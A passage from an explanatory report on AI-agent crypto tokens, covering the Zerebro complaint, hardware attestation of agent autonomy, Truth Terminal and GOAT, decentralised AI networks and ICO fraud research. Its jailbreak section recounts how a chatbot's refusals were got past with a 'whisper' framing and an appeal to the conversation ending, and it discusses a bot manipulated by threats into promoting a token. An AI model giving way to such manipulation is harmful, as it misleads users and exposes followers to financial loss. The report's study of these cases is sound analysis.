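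The toolkit reveals much less about the flagship agent. Its introduction describes the toolkit as a modular version of Zerebro's own backend, but tells users to train their own model further if they want creative output. The code shows how such an agent could post a message or send a payment, but not whether Zerebro did so without help.

The complaint is also weaker on this point than it first appears, because every agent needs people to configure and program it. The serious part of the allegation is that Zerebro could not function without the founders' direct intervention. Evidence for or against that would be in server logs and private messages.

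Some of the feats that promoters credited to the agent are hard to imagine without human help. A Blockworks profile lists "autonomous Bitcoin inscriptions" (data stored on Bitcoin's blockchain), partnerships with lending services and a signing to a music DAO. In December 2024 Cortes promoted an article saying Zerebro had "bootstrapped itself" into becoming an Ethereum validator, a computer that helps confirm transactions and whose operator must lock up a deposit. Anyone can look up the deposit, but someone also has to supply the machine and install the software, and the claim that Zerebro did this itself needs proof.

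The complaint is more plausible about the launch website and the paid models, which show little sign of having been finished. But the founders often spoke of these in the future tense. In a December 2024 post that Coinlive reported, Yu said the team was building Zentients and ZerePy was still at an early stage. On Bankless in January 2025, he said "We'll be making that public to users", through an interface for other people's agents.

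Beckwith would have to show that the founders knew their progress reports described work that had not been done, because a broken promise is not a lie if the person who made it expected to keep it. One report, which Cortes posted on 11 January 2025, listed work on the website's blockchain programs and backend. If the founders invented that work, the list would be strong evidence for Beckwith, but if the work was done, Zentients may be a project that failed.

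So far, only the plaintiff's account is available. There were no public reports of an answer from the defendants or a ruling by early December 2026, though the court may have one on file.

### What could prove autonomy

Beckwith argues in the complaint that buyers could not check whether Zerebro was autonomous because only the founders had access to the model and the internal tools. This description fits most agent tokens, but developers can give outsiders better evidence.

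The main tool for supporting a claim that an AI agent acts on its own is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read the secrets of a program running inside the TEE or alter the program while it runs. If the program generates a private key inside the TEE and never sends it out, no developer can keep a copy.

A social media account is harder to hand over, because a person set it up and knows the password. Members of Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots solved this for a bot called TEE_HEE, which had no token attached:

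1. The developers gave the sealed program the login for an email account that had no recovery options. The program changed the password to one that only it knew.
2. The program logged in to the bot's X account, set another new password and linked the account to that email address.
3. It removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions, so that nobody could get back in through them.
4. It obtained permission to post through X's interface for software, and then posted every 30 minutes.

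Remote attestation lets outsiders check that the sealed program is the one the developers published. The TEE produces a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software, and the signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, in this case Intel. Anyone can build the published code, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the certificate. TEE_HEE's certificate also included the name of its X account, which the program could add only after it had taken over the account.

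This is good evidence about keys and passwords, but attestation shows which program ran, and that program may still take orders from a person. For example, the code could fetch its trading instructions every morning from a web page that the founder edits, and the certificate would still be valid. Somebody would have to read the code to find this out. Similarly, Allen and colleagues note that a trusted system can prove that information came from a particular website, but not that the information is correct.

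TEE_HEE also depended on an outside service for its language model. Its memory and control program were inside the TEE, but its questions went to the model through OpenRouter, which the developers trusted to pass on the real answers. The developers disclosed this and two other limits. They could shut the machine down, and the system would give them the passwords back after seven days, ending TEE_HEE's exclusive control of its accounts.

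An agent without such a certificate may still be fully independent, and its developer may merely lack the time or skill to prove it. Nous Research therefore goes too far when it concludes that an agent without one is "just a sophisticated puppet". Buyers can reasonably say only that they don't know whether the agent is independent. A plan to use sealed hardware isn't proof either. ai16z announced such a plan on its first day, when its agents were still on test servers.

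Mathematical methods can also prove that a given model produced a given answer. They avoid the need to trust a chip, but they take a lot of computing power and don't show that the model will behave as promised. More flexible agents are harder to check. Xia and colleagues note that developers can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

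The easiest evidence to provide is a public log of everything the agent receives and does. With a complete log, readers could answer several of the five questions, since they could see the prompts, drafts and trades in order. But the operator usually writes the log and can leave out human instructions or rejected drafts. Storing the log on a blockchain stops the operator from changing entries later, but not from recording false ones in the first place.

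Logs are more useful when their timing is hard to fake. An operator could publish a cryptographic hash of the agent's reasoning before each trade and reveal the full text afterwards. Readers could then check that the explanation was written before the trade and not changed later, but they still wouldn't know whether the agent or a person wrote it.

### Judging a claim at its date

In October 2024, an AI agent that handled money without supervision was a novelty, and buyers had good reason to ask whether a project's agent existed. In 2026, agents that browse the web and make purchases are consumer products. An agent that trades by itself is now technically ordinary, so a new project's claim to have one is no longer suspicious just because it sounds ambitious.

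Later progress doesn't make an earlier claim true. Someone who bought ai16z in its first week because an AI was supposedly managing the fund relied on a claim about that week. The relevant evidence is what the software did then and who held the keys, even if Walters or anyone else could easily build such an agent today.

As AI agents have improved, sellers of new tokens can more easily build one that acts on its own, or falsely claim to have done so and be believed. Autonomy has also become a weaker selling point. Now that anyone can subscribe to an agent that buys things, a token's seller has to explain what their agent does better, which for a trading agent means showing its returns.

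## Claims of danger and of safety

Sellers who have no returns to show can use the language of AI risk instead. Some hint that their agent is dangerous and therefore powerful. Others argue that AI is dangerous when a few companies control it, and that spreading ownership through a token makes it safer. AI researchers seriously debate versions of both ideas, so buyers can't dismiss the pitches outright.

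### Jailbreaking and sentience

AI companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests. Jailbreaking means getting a chatbot past those refusals, usually with a carefully worded prompt. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes how this worked on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. Shanahan told the model that nobody would see its reply if it whispered, then asked for a story about its situation. It wrote one about an AI that longed to speak more freely, then discussed its own consciousness. In another conversation, the model refused to role-play losing its sanity, citing possible harm to people it talked to afterwards. It complied once Shanahan pointed out that this copy of the model would stop existing when the chat ended.

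Shanahan changed only the text the model was responding to in both conversations, not the model itself. A jailbreak can bring out an ability that refusals were hiding, so a chatbot that declines to recommend coins may start recommending them. But its recommendations will be no better than its existing knowledge of markets allows. Zerebro's founders planned to charge for access to "jailbroken" models, which would refuse fewer requests. A novelist or a security researcher might pay for that, but it is no reason to expect trading profits.

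A better argument for jailbreaking is that it makes models more original. Andy Ayrey, who built the chatbot Truth Terminal, told Pirate Wires in 2025 that language models can combine existing ideas in ways nobody has tried, and that the usual rules block many of those combinations. This argument is plausible for jokes and invented religions. Originality could even matter to holders of a meme coin, since a strange chatbot attracts more attention than a polite one, but it is much less relevant to a fund.

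Hints of sentience are vaguer. Zentients, the name of Zerebro's planned launch website, looks like a play on "sentient", and The Defiant called Truth Terminal sentient in the headline *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*. A chatbot's own statement that it is conscious is poor evidence, because its training data contains a lot of human writing about consciousness and it can easily play the part. Shanahan and Singler see little reason to take such statements at face value. They also point out that the chatbots of early 2024 did no computing between messages, so a line like "I often think about human history" could not have described an ongoing activity.

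They also don't treat the models as merely repeating text, and they leave open whether the models are conscious. Buyers don't need to settle this, because consciousness would not give token holders a claim on the agent's earnings or prevent the agent from losing money.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal is the best example of an AI whose apparent wildness raised a token's price. Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, began in March 2024 by having two copies of Claude 3 Opus talk to each other indefinitely and publishing the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models invented a religion around "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey then wrote a paper about the religion with Claude's help.

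Ayrey next fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70B, a model that anyone can download, mainly on his conversations with Claude. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he says the training data was perhaps 500 megabytes. He had wanted a copy of himself, but according to Pirate Wires, a coding mistake filled the data with moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. The resulting model was crude, attention-seeking and obsessed with the goatse religion.

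#### Who wrote the posts and held the money

The bot started posting on X in June 2024. Ayrey has always admitted to some role in it, but his descriptions of that role vary. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* quotes him as saying that its "tweets are its own", although he checked them before posting. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, reports that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts the bot replied to. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected among alternative continuations of the text, picked out the salient parts and generated more from there, which is closer to editing. So the model wrote the words, but Ayrey strongly influenced which ones the public saw. Even a16z's *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, a list of the firm's grants, refers to Ayrey's agents as "semi-autonomous".

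Andreessen made his own grant in July 2024, after Ayrey posted the bot's ideas for spending $5 million. He negotiated publicly with the bot's account. The bot's posts included a request for money for hardware and further training, and a proposal for a token that only people who had engaged with the bot enough could buy. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who controlled the bot and could shut it down at any moment, and that both men were playing along with the joke. Lazar agrees that the bot could act only through Ayrey. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which was pointless because a person would have had to make the payment.

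#### How the coin appeared

Some users had courted the bot since July in the hope of getting its promised token, but the coin that made it famous was somebody else's. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, gives this timeline for the night of 10 October 2024:

- 10:11 pm: the bot posts about an invented species, Goatseus Maximus.
- 11:17 pm: a crypto enthusiast links it to a newly created coin of almost the same name, GOAT.
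- 1:16 am: Ayrey asks the bot whether it endorses the coin.
- 1:28 am: the bot says yes.

Somebody created GOAT on the launchpad Pump.fun, but nobody has publicly established who. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot did it, though he had talked in August of doing something similar. The bot posted a wallet address at a user's invitation so that people could send it GOAT, and the wallet came to hold about 1.93 million tokens. When the price reached $0.52, these were worth $1 million on paper, and newspapers described the bot as the first AI millionaire. The coin's market capitalisation later reached $1.3 billion.

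By late October, Ayrey reported that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth more than $800,000. It is unclear whether he held any when he asked the bot for its endorsement. Lazar does not accuse him of wrongdoing and describes him as delighted by the absurdity. But Ayrey filtered the bot's posts, had prompted its endorsement, and stood to gain from the coin, so buyers should have been skeptical of its posts about the coin.

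The token's price once plunged because somebody took a spelling mistake as a sign that a human was writing the posts. The inference was wrong, since language models can misspell words, but the reaction suggests that some people had bought the token because they believed a machine was writing the posts.

#### What was dangerous about it

The LessWrong post *Truth Terminal* concludes that AI can manipulate markets. It also calls the bot a sleeper agent, which is a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. Its evidence is that the bot did not mention goatse in its first three weeks on X and then kept mentioning it. But the post also says that Ayrey trained the bot on his paper about the goatse religion, and a model trained on a subject will probably mention it eventually.

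The claim about markets has better support. When the bot briefly endorsed another coin, Russell, the coin's price rose 30% within hours. With GOAT, however, the bot supplied a joke and an endorsement, while people created the coin, asked for the endorsement and did much of the buying.

The bot's real weakness was that strangers could influence what it promoted. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the bot once posted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. This made the bot a hazard, mostly to its quarter of a million followers. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto.

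*Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), a paper in which later token sellers describe Zerebro, cites GOAT as a demonstration that AI-generated stories can have "tangible economic impacts". It presents this as an example of hyperstition, the idea that a story can make itself come true. With a meme coin, this does not require the AI to have any particular power, because people who expect the story to raise the price buy the coin, and their buying raises it.

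### Safety as a selling point

Ayrey has since made the opposite pitch. His lab, Upward Spiral, aims to help communities train AI models on their own stories and values. He argues that a large and varied population of well-meaning AIs would be safer than "a couple of monoliths owned by big labs", because the good AIs could counteract the bad ones.

Promoters of AI network tokens argue more broadly that it is dangerous for one company to control the most capable AI. That company could change the system's behaviour for everyone overnight or cut off people it dislikes, and a government could order it to do either. Every user would also be exposed to the same flaws and outages. The promoters say that if thousands of unconnected people supply the computing, data and models, no single party has that power, and a public record shows who contributed what. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a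 survey of blockchain-based AI, lists single points of failure, bias and privacy risks among the problems of centralised AI, and says tokens can be used to pay strangers for honest contributions. Some of the researchers work for FLock.io, a company that builds such a system, but the argument deserves to be taken seriously because the Fable 5 shutdown showed that dependence on a single supplier is a real problem.

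The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, the group behind the FET token, is a merger of three founding projects and a smaller one, CUDOS. It is named after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. The strongest version of its case is that somebody will build such a system, and that an open network with many owners should do it before a handful of technology firms do.

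The alliance's name describes an ambition, but its founding members contributed software for automated agents, a marketplace for AI services and a data exchange. They also planned to replace their separate tokens with a single one under common governance. That may have been a sensible way to compete with much larger companies, but it made ownership of these projects more centralised than before.

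#### Proving who is human

Worldcoin sells protection from AI bots that pass for people. Lazar describes swarms of bots on X that spotted popular memes and promoted coins named after them, so a newcomer to GOAT could hardly tell how many of its fans were people. Worldcoin's scanning device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises, turns the images into a code and checks that nobody has registered the same eyes before. The person then receives a digital ID that can show a website that its holder is a unique human, without revealing the person's name.

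Supporters argue that AI will imitate people so well that online votes, reviews and petitions will be worthless without some way to check that participants are human. That worry is reasonable, though Sam Altman co-founded both Worldcoin, which offers such a check, and OpenAI, whose models can imitate human writing.

The ID shows that a real person once looked into an Orb, but not who is typing now, because the owner may have sold the ID or handed it to a bot. It would still make swarms of bots more expensive, since each bot would need a different person's ID. The ID does not make any AI system behave better, however, and its usefulness does not necessarily make the token valuable, because a website's operator may want to know that visitors are human without wanting to own any Worldcoin.

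### How decentralised the networks are

The claim that many people own and run a network can be checked. Mafrur's review compares ten well-known projects by where their AI models run and what their tokens are for. A model runs "on-chain" when the blockchain's own computers run it and agree on the result, and "off-chain" when it runs on ordinary servers. Staking means locking up tokens as a deposit, usually to earn rewards or back a judgement.

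| Project | Where the AI runs | Main uses of the token |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch.ai | Mostly off-chain | Payments, staking, votes |
| Render | Off-chain | Rendering fees, votes |
| Bittensor | Off-chain | Access, staking |
| Ocean Protocol | Off-chain | Access to data, staking, votes |
| SingularityNET | Off-chain | Paying for AI services, votes |
| Cortex | On-chain | Transaction fees, royalties on models |
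| Numerai | Off-chain | Stakes on the quality of predictions |
| Story | Mostly off-chain | Staking, licences, royalties, fees |
| DeepBrain Chain | Off-chain | Computing fees, staking |
| Alethea AI | Off-chain | Use of AI avatars |

Only Cortex runs its models on a blockchain, and few people have adopted it. Blockchains are far too slow for large models, so the other projects have good reason to run theirs off-chain. Off-chain computing does not make a network centralised as long as many independent owners supply the servers, but it means the blockchain guarantees only the payments. A customer who pays for an answer from a large model can't easily tell whether the supplier used a smaller and cheaper one. Some projects hold the payment in escrow or keep reputation scores, which helps but does not prove that the supplier did the work properly.

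Mafrur finds that decentralised services are generally slower and harder to use than centralised ones, and may cost more. Mafrur is more hopeful about tasks that ordinary companies can't do, such as training models on medical records that never leave the hospital.

#### Who controls Bittensor

Bittensor is the most closely studied of these networks. It consists of subnets, each a market for a particular task such as generating text or storing data. In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The network creates new TAO tokens and gives 41% to the miners, 41% to the validators and 18% to whoever set up the subnet.

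The system takes the median of validators' scores, weighted by each validator's stake, and reduces scores that are too far from it. This protects against a dishonest minority, but a group with more than half of a subnet's stake can decide what counts as good work.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how many wallets such a group would need. They collected about 6.7 million daily records covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. One of their measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every wallet holds the same amount and approaches 1 if one wallet holds everything. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of all wallets' squared shares. Ten equal holders would give an HHI of 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

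| Across subnets | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the richest 1% of wallets (median) | 90% | 24% |
| Same share, lowest and highest subnet | 38% to almost 100% | 12% to 57% |
| Gini coefficient (mean) | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| HHI (median) | 0.089 | 0.049 |

An HHI of 0.089 is equivalent to about eleven equal holders, any six of whom would have a majority. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held enough stake to take control. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

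Miners' rewards also correlated more strongly with their stake than with the quality of their work. The correlation with stake was 0.5–0.8 in most subnets, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the network's own score for their work was only 0.1–0.3. Lui and Sun suggest paying more for performance and capping the stake that counts towards control.

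These figures probably overstate the concentration somewhat. They include miners, who do the work and don't need to hold much stake, which makes the distribution look more unequal. Even among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Part of a validator's stake may belong to people who have delegated their tokens to it, although the validator still does the scoring. But one person can own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it appears. Both authors work for FLock.io, which competes with Bittensor for developers and money.

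#### After the 2025 upgrade

The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new TAO among its subnets. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. Bittensor then gave every subnet its own token and let the market set the shares, at first by token price and since November 2025 by how much TAO people were putting into each subnet. More people can now influence the allocation, but their influence still depends on how much money they have.

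Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, studied the new subnet tokens over 406 days. Each trades against TAO in a standard constant-product liquidity pool. Adding Δ TAO to a pool that holds T TAO multiplies the token's price by (1 + Δ/T)², a rise of roughly 2Δ/T. Adding 10 TAO raises the price by about 2% in a pool of 1,000 TAO, but by only about 0.2% in a pool of 10,000. The same reward, put back into the pool, therefore raises a small subnet's price much more than a large one's, even if the small subnet's AI is no better.

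The prices behaved much as this predicts. Tokens of the smallest third of subnets beat those of the largest third by about 1% a day on average. After the network halved its output of new TAO in December 2025, the gap shrank from 1.17% to 0.51%, though the change in the allocation rule a month earlier may explain some of that drop. Trading costs in such small pools would have wiped out the gains on a $100,000 portfolio, so hardly anyone could have made much money from the pattern. But the pattern means that a rising subnet token is weak evidence of good AI. Maymin co-owns a project that runs on Bittensor, which if anything makes the result more credible.

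The same paper shows that there is real activity on the network. In March 2026 it had 128 active subnets working on language models, image generation, protein folding and other tasks, each with up to 256 miners and validators. They shared about $1.2 million a day in newly created TAO. This money is a subsidy from the network to its suppliers, so it doesn't show how much customers were willing to pay for the results.

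AI agents also have practical uses for crypto that don't involve AI-branded tokens. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. An agent paying for a web page has no reason to use a token that might lose a tenth of its value overnight.

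### Shared ownership and safe behaviour

If Bittensor spread its stake evenly over 100,000 people, the network would be harder for a small group to take control of, but its models would give the same answers as before. Validators reward answers according to each subnet's rules. If those rules score only usefulness, a model that writes excellent phishing emails will do well, however many people own the network.

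Lui and colleagues, who favour decentralised AI, say that decentralisation does not automatically make a system more secure. Some participants will protect their machines worse than others, which gives attackers more ways in. A permanent record can help show who supplied corrupted training data, but somebody still has to notice the corruption and keep it out of the model.

Dispersed ownership protects against some dangers, chiefly abuse of power by whoever controls the system, but it makes others worse. If a network turned out to be running a harmful model, its main selling point, that nobody can switch it off, would become a serious drawback.

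Ayrey's hope that good AIs will balance bad ones has a similar limit. This may work in public debate, where a false claim can be answered, but it works less well against a cyberattack, where the attacker may need to succeed only once. Ayrey built his own bot on Llama, which anyone can download, so no company had to approve what he trained it to do, and somebody with worse intentions would have had the same freedom.

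Neither distributed nor concentrated ownership makes AI safe, and safety claims need evidence whether they come from a token network or a company. The useful evidence is how the models respond to dangerous requests in tests and who can withdraw a model that fails, rather than how many people hold the token.

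## White papers, code and endorsements as proof of quality

Buyers of an agent token usually can't inspect the model behind it, so they have to judge the project by its white paper (the document setting out its plans), some published code, the founders' names and perhaps a celebrity endorsement.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. As Blockworks' *Crypto doesn’t have to be a market for lemons* summarises his argument, buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so both sell at the same price, which is too low for a good car and too high for a bad one. Owners of good cars then have little reason to sell, and the market fills with bad ones.

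The seller of a good project therefore wants to send a signal, meaning an action from which buyers can infer what the seller knows. A signal separates good projects from bad ones only if it costs bad projects so much more to send that faking it doesn't pay. Suppose a founder's tokens are worth $5 million if buyers believe in the project and $1 million if they don't. A polished white paper costs $20,000 whether or not the product exists. Honest and dishonest founders both gain $4 million by publishing one, so they all do, and buyers can't use the paper to tell them apart.

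Suppose founders can irreversibly lock up their tokens for two years. A founder with a working product expects the tokens to be worth $4 million by then, so he locks them up rather than sell them for $1 million today. A founder with no product expects them to be worthless by then, so he sells today. Buyers can infer from the lock that the founder believes in the project, though he may still be wrong.

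### How much fraud there was among ICOs

The token sales of 2017 and 2018 are a good test of these signals of quality. Promoters could put almost anything in a white paper, and researchers have since compared many of these papers with what happened next. Their estimates of fraud depend heavily on what they counted.

Hornuf, Kück and Schwienbacher (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings, Information Disclosure, and Fraud*, examined 1,393 ICOs that ended before July 2018. They searched Google for each name together with words like "scam" and "phishing". A case was "suspected" if reputable media reported deceit, and "confirmed" if a regulator, another government agency or the issuer itself acknowledged it. They also confirmed cases in which the issuer went silent within two weeks of the sale. A bad business plan was not enough. They found 274 ICOs with at least one case of fraud, or 19.7%. Some ICOs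 appear more than once in this breakdown:

| Type | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing or hacking | 28 | 128 |
| Issuer disappears with the money | 21 | 25 |
| Pump and dump | 31 | 1 |
| Ponzi scheme (paying old investors with new investors' money) | 27 | 0 |
| Securities fraud | 13 | 3 |
| Other, such as fake teams | 68 | 18 |

The 19.7% includes phishing, which mostly means that outsiders tricked investors into paying the wrong wallet, making the issuer a victim too. Fraud by issuers affected 10.5% of the sample, but only 46 of those cases were confirmed, at most 3.3% of the sample. Those 46 may include some sales of unregistered securities, which are illegal even without a lie. However, the method misses any fraud that nobody had reported by January 2019.

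Failure was more common than fraud among ICOs. *Initial Coin Offerings* (Howell, Niessner and Yermack, 2018) followed 1,519 ICOs and found that 30% had failed by November 2018, meaning they had no active website, no listing on CoinMarketCap and no other sign of activity online. The failures include frauds, but also honest ventures that ran out of money.

### What white papers revealed

Hornuf and colleagues also found that what an ICO disclosed hardly helped to predict fraud. Only 28.5% of the fraud cases explained how they would spend the money, compared with 45.4% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant for fraud as a whole once the researchers controlled for other features. Large fundraising totals were not a sign of legitimacy either. The fraud cases raised $41.4 million on average, compared with $11.1 million for the others, although a single $4.2 billion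 offering accounts for nearly $20 million of the higher figure.

Some frauds spent heavily to look respectable. Benebit ran a Twitter account for more than a year before its ICO, spent about $500,000 on marketing and got high ratings from review sites. Its team page showed photos of staff at a British school. The people behind it raised $2.7 million and disappeared. Heavy spending can fail to distinguish good projects from bad ones if a fraud earns back several times what it spends.

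*Credible Disclosure Signals in Unregulated Markets* (Hu, Leone and Zhang) found that white papers with more project-specific information were less likely to be fraudulent. Investors only partly noticed this link. General padding, originality and readability made no difference to the likelihood of fraud.

In *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, Momtaz (2019) used language-analysis software to study 495 token offerings and found that issuers systematically exaggerated in their white papers. Those who exaggerated raised significantly more money in less time, but their tokens had lower initial returns once trading began, and their ventures were more likely to fail. Momtaz argues that exaggeration raised money because each small buyer had too little at stake to check a claim, and no institution checked it beforehand or punished it afterwards. Once a token traded, he argues, its market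 price pooled what all the buyers knew. He calls the exaggeration a subtle form of fraud, but software that analyses wording can't establish intent, because a sincere enthusiast may write much like a liar.

On this theory, issuers should gain little from exaggeration when they sell tokens through launchpads, because those tokens trade from the start. But the price of ai16z peaked two months after Protos reported that people, rather than an AI, were running its fund, so traders can take a long time to react even when a false claim has been publicly corrected.

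### Promises and the code behind them

ICO promoters had an apparent solution to the problem of trust. They could write their promises into the token's own program, which would then enforce them automatically. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, checked whether promoters did this. They took the 50 ICOs that had raised the most in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total, and compared the white papers, websites and sale agreements with the code. For 45 of the tokens they could read enough of the code to check these promises:

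| Promise | Projects that made it | Of these, found in the code |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the supply of tokens | 40 | 29 |
| Destroying some tokens later | 19 | 12 |
| Releasing insiders' tokens gradually (vesting) | 36 | 11 |

Of the 36 projects that promised vesting, the lock-up in the example above, 25 gave buyers no assurance beyond the promise itself. In 12 of the 50 projects, somebody could also change how the token worked after the sale, and eight of these had not disclosed it. Polybius, a planned digital bank, had told buyers it would modify its program to let them vote. But its code let the developers propose an entirely new program for the tokens, which took effect after three days for any holder who didn't opt out.

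Cohney and colleagues measured mismatches between promises and code, which don't prove fraud because a founder can keep a promise that isn't in the code. But their results suggest that buyers weren't paying for enforceable promises. Tokens with a vesting promise had better returns than those without one, but whether the promise was in the code made no visible difference. Of the five most popular English-language ICO rating sites, only one posted anything about code quality.

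### The case for open code and named founders

Some signals did correlate with an issuer's success. Howell and colleagues counted how many people on LinkedIn listed each issuer as their employer in November 2018, and looked for features of the ICO associated with a larger staff. Issuers that had published code on GitHub had 72% more employees and an 11% lower probability of failure. Staff numbers were also 71% higher for issuers with earlier venture capital, 34% higher for those with vesting, and 26% higher for those with a founder who had started a company before. A founder's background in computer science was associated with 10% more employees and a slightly lower risk of failure.

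These percentages are less impressive than they sound because the median issuer had three employees. They are also correlations, and competent teams probably both publish code and hire people without one causing the other. Having a group on the messaging app Telegram was also correlated with success, and anyone can open one for free. Still, a buyer in 2017 who preferred projects with public code and experienced founders would probably have avoided some failures.

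Hornuf and colleagues found that publishing code raised the probability of fraud by about seven percentage points, but the increase came from phishing and hacking by outsiders. They found no significant link between public code and fraud by issuers. They suggest that open code makes attacks easier, which may be true of hacking, but a phisher mainly needs a list of email addresses. Perhaps well-known projects were more likely both to publish code and to attract thieves.

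### Papers after language models

White papers were cheap to fake even before language models. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language crypto news site, covered a report in which paid white paper writers said that start-ups rarely cared about the contents and just wanted to raise money. But a start-up still had to find and pay a writer, and it was hard to write pages of detail about a product that didn't exist.

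A language model can now write a white paper in minutes for almost nothing. It can invent as much project-specific detail as the promoter wants, so the one useful trait that Hu and colleagues found is probably no longer reliable. It can also write in a sober tone, so searching for exaggerated wording would miss the more careful frauds.

AI projects can also imitate research. The *Complaint for Damages* against Zerebro's founders alleges that they formatted their white papers like academic publications, with diagrams and references to established ideas. No reply has been reported so far. The format doesn't prove that the work is genuine or fake, because real researchers also post unreviewed papers online.

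Readers can check whether a white paper's references exist and support the claims they are cited for. They can also check whether the paper reports a result that others could reproduce, with a named model, a published test and a comparison with a simpler method, rather than just a diagram with boxes labelled "memory" and "planning".

A white paper's omissions can be more informative than its contents. According to a summary of ICO research on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, only 26% of white papers mentioned restrictions on insiders' tokens, 4% mentioned risks specific to the venture and fewer than 2% gave any financial information. Another easy check is to compare what a project tells different audiences. *Trust but verify*, a study of 5,935 ICOs, found discrepancies between listing websites for 34% of them.

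### Code that runs and code that people use

Code was better evidence of a project's quality in 2017, when a person had to write it. Today a coding agent can fill a repository with working functions, tests and documentation in an afternoon. A long history of changes isn't much better evidence, because Git, the program most developers use to record them, accepts whatever dates its user enters. GitHub stars are also weak evidence because people sell them.

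A reader with some technical skill can test the code by installing it on a spare computer with no crypto wallet, since the code may be malicious, and trying the main feature in the sales pitch. If that feature only works through the founders' private server, the public code is weak evidence of quality. A promoter can also copy someone else's open-source project and rename it, so it helps to search for a few distinctive lines of the code.

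Use by outsiders is harder to fake than the code itself. Good evidence includes bug reports from developers with years of unrelated work on their accounts, and independent products that would not work without the code. ZerePy has some evidence of this kind, if Huber is right that hackathon teams built on it. Payments from customers would be stronger evidence, but a seller can fake them by paying himself, just as traders can fake volume.

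Anyone can use an open-source toolkit for free, so a buyer should also check whether the code requires users to spend the token, which it often doesn't.

Language models have also made it cheaper to check a token's code. Cohney and colleagues thought it very unlikely that ordinary investors had the skills to monitor changes to a token's program. Part of Polybius's code was available only in a form meant for machines, and reading it would have required an expensive specialist. A buyer can now give a token's code to a language model and ask who can create more tokens or change the rules. The answer may contain mistakes, but it is much better than not checking. Tokens from a launchpad typically all use the same program, so there is less to find in their code, and it matters more who holds the supply.

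### Founders, podcasts and famous admirers

A false biography is easy to write. Hornuf and colleagues accepted a reverse image search, which finds other places where a photo has appeared, as one form of proof that a team was fake. Such a search would have exposed Benebit's use of teachers' photos, but it can't match a computer-generated face to a real person. A better check is to look for records of the founder that predate the token, such as talks, papers or code, or to ask the founder's claimed university or former employer.

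Real names give buyers some protection, because a founder who can be sued and wants to work again has more to lose by lying than an anonymous one. But a true credential only shows what a founder might be able to build. The complaint against Zerebro's founders mentions LinkedIn profiles listing experience at Google and credentials from Stanford. Even if the profiles were accurate, buyers still had to find out whether the product worked.

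According to the same complaint, the founders' appearance on the podcast Bankless also made Zerebro look legitimate, partly because they answered technical questions live. Doing this takes some fluency, but a host who asks how a system will work isn't auditing it. A recording is more useful months later, when listeners can compare the founders' promises with what they delivered. It also matters whether the host owns the token or took money for the interview. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the boxer Floyd Mayweather Jr. and the music producer DJ Khaled with failing to disclose payments for promoting ICOs. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

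Some ICOs made up their backers. Titanium Blockchain falsely claimed partnerships with companies such as Boeing, PayPal and Walt Disney. DeCLOUDs, a planned trading platform for precious metals, used a photo to suggest that a German bank had invested €5 million. Its founders disappeared with the buyers' money. Buyers can check claims like these in a few minutes by contacting the supposed partner.

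Genuine attention from a famous investor is harder to interpret. Marc Andreessen posted about ai16z, but posting put none of his money at risk, and it suggests only that he enjoyed the joke. An investment is a stronger signal, because the investor has money at stake and has probably asked to see the product. That may be why venture capital was among the best predictors in Howell and colleagues' data. But the strength of the signal depends on the terms of the investment. Of the ICOs they studied, 43% held a pre-sale, and pre-sale buyers usually got a discount. An investor who paid half the public price and can sell on the first day may make money even if the project is worthless.

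## Coins that use the names of real AI companies and developers

Sellers who can't get a famous backer can use a famous name instead. Coins called "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" or "Claud" exploit someone else's reputation. Some are only a way to speculate on the name. Others are used to lure people and steal from them, and some schemes use the name without any coin.

### From a headline to a coin

Suppose an AI company announces a model called Heron at noon.

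1. At 12:02 a stranger opens a launchpad, types in "Heron" and uploads the model's logo. He adds links to the company's real website and its account on X.
2. The launchpad publishes the token's program at an address on the blockchain, a long string of characters that no other token there shares. The name is only text inside the program, so anyone else can use it too.
3. Trading begins at once, against a bonding curve or a liquidity pool.
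4. Price sites detect the new token automatically and give it a page with a chart.
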